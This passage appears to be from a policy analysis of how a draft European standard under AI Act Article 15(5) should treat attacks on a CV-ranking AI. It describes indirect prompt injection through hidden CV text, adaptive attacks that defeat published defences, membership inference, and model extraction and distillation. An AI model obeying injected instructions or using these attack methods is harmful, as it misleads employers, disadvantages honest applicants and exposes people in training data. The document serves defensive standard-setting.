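The draft treats hidden instructions of this kind as indirect prompt injection. Article 15(5) does not mention prompt injection, but it does cover "inputs designed to cause the AI model to make a mistake", with adversarial examples and model evasion in brackets. A model that puts a weak applicant first has made a mistake, even if it was obeying an instruction, because the provider built it to rank applicants on merit.

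The draft's definition of model evasion supports this reading, since it sets no limit on the size of the change. Hidden text would then fall under both Clause 10.3, on adversarial attacks and model evasion, and the short Clause 10.6, on generative AI. Clause 10.3 has headings for all five verbs, so a provider that looked only at Clause 10.6 might try to prevent injections without planning how to detect one or correct the rankings afterwards. An injection that makes the model reveal its scoring instructions would instead be a confidentiality attack.

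A fairly simple defence for the CV ranker is for the company to turn each CV into an image, read back the visible text, and flag any file where this differs from the text stored in the file. This would catch white text, but not an instruction written in plain view. The company can also deny the ranker access to email and other software, so that a successful injection can only distort a ranking.

### How often injections succeed in 2026

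OpenAI reported in October 2026 that its GPT-6 Sol model resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). The figure for indirect injections is the relevant one for a system that reads documents written by strangers.

Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 5 measure how often attacks succeed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* reports that no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. On a broader benchmark, attackers allowed 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time, against 5.5% for the earlier Opus 4.8. With one attempt, the rates were 0.2% and 0.5%, according to TechFeed. Anthropic developed this benchmark with the security firm Gray Swan and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. It has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attack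 patterns, and replaced an older benchmark on which Claude models had come close to a perfect score.

The improvement from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 is probably real, because both were given the same test. But even a 0.2% success rate could matter in recruitment. If that rate held for the CV ranker and 10,000 applicants each tried one attack, about 20 would succeed. Applicants can also share a text that works, and the average over many different attacks would then be a poor guide to how often attacks succeed. The published rates also may not apply to the ranker, because the company has fine-tuned a different model.

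Prompt injection succeeds much more often when the attacker can make repeated attempts, but the size of the increase is hard to predict. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on a model from 2025 succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the last two figures would be about 38% and 99%. Some targets apparently can't be breached however often the attacker tries, so nobody can calculate the rate for 100 attempts from the rate for one.

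A score of zero may also reflect the choice of attacks. PromptArmor, a security company, says its *FrontierBreach* is the only known benchmark on which any attack succeeds against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The company has a commercial interest in finding such attacks, but a single success is enough to show that zeros on other benchmarks did not mean the model was immune.

### Attackers who know the defence

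In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, where users get a model to break its own safety rules. For most of the defences, the original evaluations had found success rates near zero for attackers. The researchers used adaptive attacks, which are designed around the defence they face. A program with plenty of computing power proposes candidate texts, scores how close each comes to working and revises the best ones. More than 500 people also competed to break the defences by hand.

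The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences. Against two defences that use extra wording to keep the model on its task, the success rate rose from as low as 1% with a fixed set of attacks to above 95% with adaptive ones. Against a model trained to resist injections, it rose from 2% to 96%. Four separate detectors did little better, although one held the rate to 71%. On a selected subset of cases, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded 100% of the time.

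These results cast doubt on several measures in AESIA's guide. The Spanish agency recommends adding known adversarial examples to the training data, but Nasr and colleagues found that training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones. Adversarial training works better because it generates new attacks as the model learns, but it protects only against the kind of change used in training. AESIA also suggests using separate networks to detect adversarial inputs, though an attacker can often fool the detector and the model together. Its advice to record inputs and flag extremely similar ones looks more useful, since an adaptive attacker usually has to submit many versions of the same CV. That would not help if the attacker developed the attack on a copy of the base model, which anyone can download. AESIA warns about such transferred attacks and advises avoiding widely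 used models where possible.

Nasr and colleagues did not test the 2026 models, but their work is still relevant to the newer figures because a benchmark with a fixed list of attack patterns does not show what an attacker could achieve by designing attacks specifically for Opus 5.

Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that adversarial problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate since the field moved from image classifiers to language models. Research on image classifiers limits how much an attacker can change an image, but a prompt injection can be any text of any length, so researchers have no agreed simplified problem on which to compare defences. Search algorithms also work less well on words than on pixels, so people still find some of the best attacks by hand. Developers also update commercial models without notice, so a result may be impossible to repeat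 a few months later.

They also consider the opposing view that newer models are clearly harder to attack. They accept that this may be true of average attacks, but see hardly any improvement against the worst ones. The 2026 figures are further evidence of progress against average attacks, but they don't settle whether models have become better at resisting the worst ones.

Researchers often struggle to decide whether a chatbot's answer is harmful enough to count as a successful attack. The CV ranker doesn't have this problem, because testers can submit the same CV with and without the hidden text and count how many places it moves. Many high-risk systems have similarly narrow outputs, so a standard could define a successful attack on them even though it cannot list every attack.

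### What a pass would show

Clause 11.5, on adversarial testing, has headings for identifying relevant attacks, for designing and running tests, and for "Attacker knowledge assumptions". These assumptions could determine a test's result. One defence in Nasr and colleagues' study runs the model a second time with a different task and checks whether it takes the same actions. Attacks on this defence succeeded 76% of the time when the attacker knew nothing about the check and 95% when the attacker knew how it worked.

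Nasr and colleagues distinguish attackers who have the whole model, those who see its scores, and those who see only its final answers. An applicant may learn only whether she got an interview, while an employer sees scores and an employee of the provider may have the whole model. If the final standard lets providers choose which kind of attacker to assume, the recruitment company could test against the applicant alone and get a much better result. Security engineers normally assume that the attacker knows the design, which would be a sensible default here.

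A fixed test suite is cheap to run and repeatable, and it lets an authority compare providers. Passing shows that a system resists the attacks in the suite, but developers can train on those attacks, and the suite will become outdated. Anthropic could replace its benchmark when its models neared a perfect score, whereas a European standard would have to go through drafting, enquiry and citation again to update its suite.

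A fixed pass mark is meaningful only for a specified test and number of attempts. Opus 4.5 would have met a 5% limit on successful attacks if attackers had one attempt, but far exceeded it if they had ten. Image classifiers have the same problem, although attacks on them are better understood. One model on RobustBench scored 71.28% against the leaderboard's standard set of attacks but 64.20% when researchers added to the set, so it would have passed a 70% mark only on the standard set. Another scored 75.28% on the standard set, higher than the current leader, but fell to 73.10% under further attacks.

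A red team with a set budget, which might come under Clause 11.8, can adapt its attacks to the defence. If the team breaks the ranker, the test has proved that the ranker is vulnerable. If it fails, the company has learned only that this team could not break the ranker in, say, ten days with the access it had. A weaker team would have made the product look safer, so the report needs to give the team's experience, access and time along with the result.

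There is a good case for a minimum test, because it would still remove weak systems. The ordinary classifier on RobustBench scores 0.0%, and several published defences score below 2%. Nasr and colleagues themselves accept that detectors stop some unsophisticated attacks. Most applicants who try to cheat will probably paste in text they found online, and a ranker that this text can manipulate should not be on sale.

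Under a harmonised standard, passing a fixed test suite could support a presumption of conformity, even if the suite's designers meant it only as a minimum. In its 2025 taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, AI 100-2, the US standards institute NIST also acknowledges that robustness can conflict with accuracy, many defences lack theoretical guarantees, and reliable benchmarks are scarce. A standard could reduce the risk of giving a pass too much legal weight by making the fixed suite an initial requirement and separately requiring an adaptive test with a stated budget. This would fit the Commission's demand for verifiable criteria, since an assessor can verify that the adaptive test took place and that the company fixed what it found.

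### What model flaws add

The draft's definition of a model flaw refers to a weakness "that is exploited" to compromise the system, which conflicts with its note that flaws exist independently of attacks. Taken literally, the definition excludes a weakness that nobody has exploited yet. The note makes more sense, because Clause 10.5 has a heading for preventing flaws, and a provider can hardly prevent a flaw that exists only once someone exploits it. Changing the wording to "can be exploited", as in the draft's definition of an operational vulnerability, would remove the conflict.

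The note appears to treat susceptibility to adversarial examples as a flaw. Another note traces flaws to design choices, errors in implementation and "insufficient constraints on model behaviour", and a classifier whose accuracy drops from 94.78% to 0.0% under tiny changes seems to fit that description. If so, nearly every image classifier has a flaw that no known method fully removes, and Clause 10.5 would repeat Clause 10.3. AESIA avoids the repetition by dealing with adversarial inputs separately. It divides the remaining flaws into those in the model and those that arise when a company connects the model to other software.

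The category is more useful for weaknesses whose cause the provider can find and correct. If the ranker's score keeps rising as an applicant repeats a keyword, exploiting this is model evasion, but the company could have found the problem without imagining an attacker. If the company set up the system to give the model CV text and scoring instructions without separating them, that would be a flaw too, because the draft counts system prompts and integration settings as configuration. It might also be an operational vulnerability, since that definition mentions configuration as well.

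Some attacks may fit only the "model flaws" category in Article 15(5)'s list. AESIA describes attacks that overload an AI system's computing resources. For example, a CV that sent the ranker into an extremely long calculation could stop other applicants' CVs from being ranked before a deadline. It would not poison anything or reveal a secret, and it might not cause a wrong answer. The draft's definition of a flaw includes weaknesses that compromise reliability, so the ranker's lack of a limit on computing time would count.

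Clause 11.7, "Model or algorithm exploitation testing", could contain some of the more checkable tests in the standard. The company could state in advance how far a CV's score may move and how long the calculation may take, then repeat a keyword 50 times, reorder the CV's sections or submit a 500-page document. An assessor could rerun each test and check whether the results stayed within those limits. Passing would rule out only the flaws that somebody had thought to test for.

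## Model extraction, membership inference and other confidentiality attacks

A confidentiality attack can leave the CV ranker working perfectly, because the attacker only wants to learn something from it. Article 15(5) mentions "confidentiality attacks" without defining or listing them. CEN-CENELEC's definition covers secrets about the training data, the model's parameters and its system prompts (the hidden instructions a provider gives it). A note gives model inversion, membership inference and model extraction as examples, but of these the draft defines only model extraction, as another name for model theft.

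According to a second note, confidentiality attacks exploit a system's outputs, responses or interfaces. This is hard to reconcile with the definition of model theft, which includes copying a model through direct access. For example, an employee who copies the model file onto a memory stick commits model theft without using the system's outputs.

| Attack | What the attacker learns from the CV ranker | Who suffers first |
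|---|---|---|
| Membership inference | Whether a particular application was in the training data | The applicant |
| Model inversion | Details of the applications in the training data | The applicant |
| Model input theft | CVs that other employers are submitting | The applicant |
| Model extraction | Enough of the model to build a copy | The provider |
| System prompt theft | The hidden scoring instructions | The provider |

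Membership alone can be sensitive. Suppose an applicant's current employer has her CV and uses the same ranker. If the employer can work out that her CV was in the training data, it learns that she has been applying elsewhere.

In model inversion, an attacker who knows most of a job application might try different reasons for a two-year gap in it and keep the one that gets the most confident score. The result may only reflect a general pattern among applicants with gaps, which a model trained without this applicant's CV would also show. Her record has leaked only if the guess is more accurate than one made using such a model.

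Model extraction and prompt theft fit less well in a law about health, safety and fundamental rights. If a competitor copies the ranker, the company loses sales, but no applicant gets a worse ranking. A better reason to include these attacks is that they make other attacks easier. For example, a copy of the ranker would help someone prepare the transferred attacks that AESIA warns about, which would put honest applicants at a disadvantage.

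### Membership inference as a statistical test

A model usually fits the records it was trained on slightly better than new ones. High confidence is weak evidence by itself that a CV was in the training data, because any competent model will recommend a strong candidate with high confidence. The attacker needs to know how confident the model would have been if it had not been trained on that CV.

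The likelihood ratio attack, or LiRA, estimates this with reference models. The attacker trains many models that resemble the target, some with the record and some without it, and fits a bell curve to each group's results on the record. The attacker then calculates

Λ(x) = p_in(f(x)) / p_out(f(x)),

where f(x) is the target's result on record x, and p_in and p_out are the heights of the two curves at that point. Suppose the models trained without the CV give "invite" an average probability of 0.70, those trained with it 0.80, and both groups have a standard deviation of 0.05. If the ranker gives 0.82, the ratio is about 16, so this result is 16 times as likely if the CV was in the training data.

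Researchers often summarise a membership inference attack by its AUC, the probability that it gives a random member of the training data a higher score than a random non-member. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. An attack that identifies 5% of members with certainty and guesses about the rest has an AUC of only 0.525, but it exposes 500 people in a training set of 10,000.

*Powerful Training-Free Membership Inference Against Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) recounts that the work that introduced LiRA therefore argued for a different measure, the true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate. This is the share of members that the attack identifies when its threshold is strict enough that only, say, 0.1% of non-members exceed it. The threshold has to be strict because non-members usually far outnumber members. If an attacker checks a million CVs of which 10,000 were in the training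 data, a false-positive rate of 1% produces 9,900 false alarms.

### What strong attacks achieve

In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 reference models on web text, with between 10 million and 1 billion parameters each. Most attacks used 128 of these models. When a model was trained on each text once, with the usual amount of data for its size, the attacks' AUC stayed below 0.7, and it was 0.553 for the largest model.

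The attack worked better when a model had trained on the same data repeatedly. Its AUC against one model rose from 0.573 after one pass through the data to 0.797 after ten. A company that fine-tunes on a few thousand applications may well make several passes, so the lower figures could understate the risk for the CV ranker.

Hayes and colleagues also checked whether an attacker could recover the texts themselves. Of the 1,000 texts with the highest membership scores, 713 were in the training data. Yet an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts to have a 90% chance of extracting even the most exposed of these. A provider that tests only whether its model reproduces training data could therefore miss a membership leak.

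In *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) gave the attacker an unusually good reference model. They re-ran a late stage of training for OLMo 2 1B, an open language model. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents for source, length and difficulty, and added one document from each pair, chosen by coin flip, to the training data. The reference model came from the developer's own run, which used the same data without the inserted documents, so the attacker could compare the model's behaviour with and without them.

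For new documents that the model saw once, the attack's AUC was 0.767, but it identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-positive rate and 0.19% at a 0.1% rate. Allowing for the random variation within each document raised these detection rates to 8.8% and 2.94%.

Some documents were much easier to detect than others. When Banaei and colleagues set a separate threshold for each kind of document, the simpler version of the attack detected 52% of short posts from the question site StackExchange at a 1% false-positive rate, but 5.5% of scientific papers. It detected 41% of papers after the model had trained on four copies and 79% after eight, although these estimates rest on only about 100 pairs each. CVs are also short and formulaic, and monthly retraining could expose the model to the same CV many times.

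It is easier to detect that a model was trained on a collection of documents than on a single one. With a good reference model, 13 pairs, each matching a document from the collection with a similar one known to be outside the training data, were enough for an 80% chance of detecting that the collection had been used. A group of applicants might therefore be able to show that the company had used their CVs, even if none of them could prove it alone.

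### Where a standard could set a number

These experiments measure particular attacks, and someone may invent a better one. Differential privacy limits all such attacks, including ones nobody has thought of. In the usual method, the training program calculates how each record would adjust the model, shrinks any adjustment above a fixed size, adds the adjustments together and then adds random noise.

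The noise has to be large enough that, for any possible outcome, the probability with a given record in the data is at most e^ε times the probability without it, plus δ. A smaller ε means stronger protection, and δ is a tiny allowance for exceptions. An attacker's verdict of "member" is one such outcome. Its probability is the true-positive rate (TPR) if the record was in the data and the false-positive rate (FPR) if it was not, so

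TPR ≤ e^ε × FPR + δ.

With a false-positive rate of 0.1% and δ close to zero, the limits are:

| ε | Largest share of members any attack can catch |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.16% |
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 8 | No useful limit |

At ε = 8, the formula limits the share of members an attack can identify to 298%, which is no limit at all, and a companion bound on missed members lowers this only to 99.97%. Real attacks may identify far fewer members, but a provider who argues this is again relying on tests of known attacks.

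Drafters could set ε according to the harm they are willing to accept. If no attack should identify more than 1% of members at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, ε must be at most ln 10, or about 2.3. They would also have to define what ε covers. If an applicant has three CVs in the data and the guarantee is for one record, the ε for all her data could be three times as large. Retraining also increases ε. Under the simplest accounting, twelve monthly releases at ε = 1 each, all using the same record, add up to ε = 12.

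The noise reduces accuracy. In *Unlocking High-Accuracy Differentially Private Image Classification through Scale*, De, Berrada and colleagues (2022) reached 81.4% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8, whereas the ordinary classifier on RobustBench reaches 94.78%. The loss was smaller when they only fine-tuned a model already trained on other images. On ImageNet they reached 86.7% at ε = 8, about four percentage points below the best non-private result at the time. The CV ranker also starts from a trained model, but a small set of applications makes it harder to hide any one of them without obscuring the patterns in the rest. Accuracy could fall most for applicants with unusual careers, because the model has few similar records to learn from.

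AESIA recommends differential privacy and a related method called PATE. PATE resembles the voting defence against poisoned data, but the models vote, with added noise, on the labels of public examples, and the provider trains the model it releases on those labels. AESIA's worked example is a system for granting public aid. Although the system is trained on ten years of anonymised records, the provider treats membership inference as a relevant risk and uses differential privacy. The guide doesn't set a value for ε, so a provider could follow it with ε = 8 and guarantee almost no privacy.

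### Copying a model through its answers

Differential privacy hides individual records but preserves general patterns, so it does not stop a competitor from copying the ranker. The competitor could open an employer account, submit 50,000 invented CVs and train a model to reproduce their scores. If the ranker were a weighted sum of 20 features plus a constant, 21 well-chosen CVs with exact scores would reveal every weight.

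Large models are far more complicated, but parts of them are simple. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024) exploited one such part in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. The last layer of a language model multiplies a list of h internal numbers by a fixed matrix to produce a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary. The resulting lists of scores therefore lie in a space of only h dimensions, whatever the prompts. By collecting more than h lists, the researchers could work out h and recover the matrix, up to a change of coordinates. The attack revealed only this layer, and cost less than $20 for two of OpenAI's older models. OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to make it harder.

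The copying that AI companies reported in 2026 used distillation, a cruder method that trains one model on another's outputs. Developers routinely distill their own models. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese AI companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of collecting more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic also reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

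In a joint advisory on distillation in September, the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) made similar accusations against these three companies and against Alibaba, StepFun and Z.AI. The accusers are a commercial competitor and the security agencies of a rival state, so they have an interest in the matter.

Under the draft, copying "sufficient parts" of a model counts as theft. It is unclear whether this covers distillation, because a distilled model can imitate the original's behaviour with entirely different parameters.

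Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) gives a public-safety reason for preventing such copies: their developers have released them without proportionate safeguards, so people could misuse them in biology or cybersecurity. A copied CV ranker is much less dangerous, but it could still harm applicants if its seller skipped the checks for discrimination.

### Telling a copier from a good customer

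Rate limits are the simplest defence, and AESIA suggests setting them per address, user or device. They slow down a single account, but Anthropic's figures average about 670 exchanges per fraudulent account, which a busy legitimate user could easily exceed.

A provider can also reveal less in each answer. AESIA suggests rounding outputs or adding noise, so that copying the model takes more queries. Anthropic shows summaries of Claude's reasoning instead of the full text. According to a Chinese news article, *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a model trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 scored 80.4% on a programming benchmark, while one trained on summaries scored 71.8%. The CV ranker could show four broad bands instead of exact scores, but recruiters would then find it harder to notice when a score looks wrong.

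Query monitoring seems to have helped Anthropic, which also restricted access to Claude's reasoning and closed accounts. Anthropic estimates that its new methods together reduced the amount of harvested data by 90 to 99%. Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026) puts the filters' false-positive rate below 0.1%, though users can still be charged for a legitimate request that the filters block.

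Copying is harder for the CV ranker's provider to detect. Requests for hidden reasoning can look odd, such as asking Claude to translate its earlier reasoning into another language, but someone copying the ranker sends only CVs to score, as every customer does. An employer submitting 20,000 applications after a job fair looks much like a competitor submitting 20,000 invented ones. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise watching for new accounts that immediately use their full allowance, but a new customer with a backlog would do that too.

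The agencies also recommend subtly altering the answers a model gives to users suspected of copying it. If a legitimate user of a recruitment system were wrongly suspected, real applicants would get wrong scores, which is hard to reconcile with Article 15's accuracy requirement.

Watermarks are used to detect copying after it has happened and cannot prevent it. The provider hides a statistical pattern in its model's outputs and later looks for the same pattern in a suspected copy. A tool that returns one number per CV has little room to hide such a pattern without changing the rankings.

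None of these defences reliably stops membership inference. LiRA needs only one query to the target model per record, because the attacker does the rest of the computation on the reference models.

### What confidentiality testing could measure

A company could fill in several of the five headings in Clause 10.4 with rate limits, monitoring and account closures. These measures mainly protect its own model and do little for the people in its training data. "Resolve" is also hard to apply here, because the company can delete an application and retrain, but an attacker keeps anything already learned from the old model.

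Clause 11.6, "Confidentiality testing", takes up less than a page, judging by the contents list. To test for membership inference, the company could adapt Banaei and colleagues' design, using coin flips to decide which applications go into the training data. It would then measure how many of those applications the attack identifies at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. With 10,000 applications held back, that rate allows only ten false positives, so a small provider may not have enough data for a precise result. Separate results for each occupation and language would show whether some groups of applicants are more exposed than others. If the company claims a value of ε, an assessor can recalculate it from the noise level, the share of records used at each training step and the number of steps.

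To test extraction, the company could give a team 10,000 queries and count how often the team's copy picks the same ten candidates as the ranker. It would need to compare this count with that of a model built without any queries, since two sensible rankers will often agree. To test whether system prompts leak, testers could plant a meaningless code word in the instructions and try to make the model output it, though they would miss an answer that paraphrased the instructions without the code word.

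A standard could prescribe all these measurements without setting thresholds for them. Unless the full text sets them, the provider would choose the value of ε, the number of queries allowed to the attacker and the acceptable similarity of a copy. By choosing ε, the provider would also decide how much accuracy future applicants should lose to protect the people whose records trained the model.
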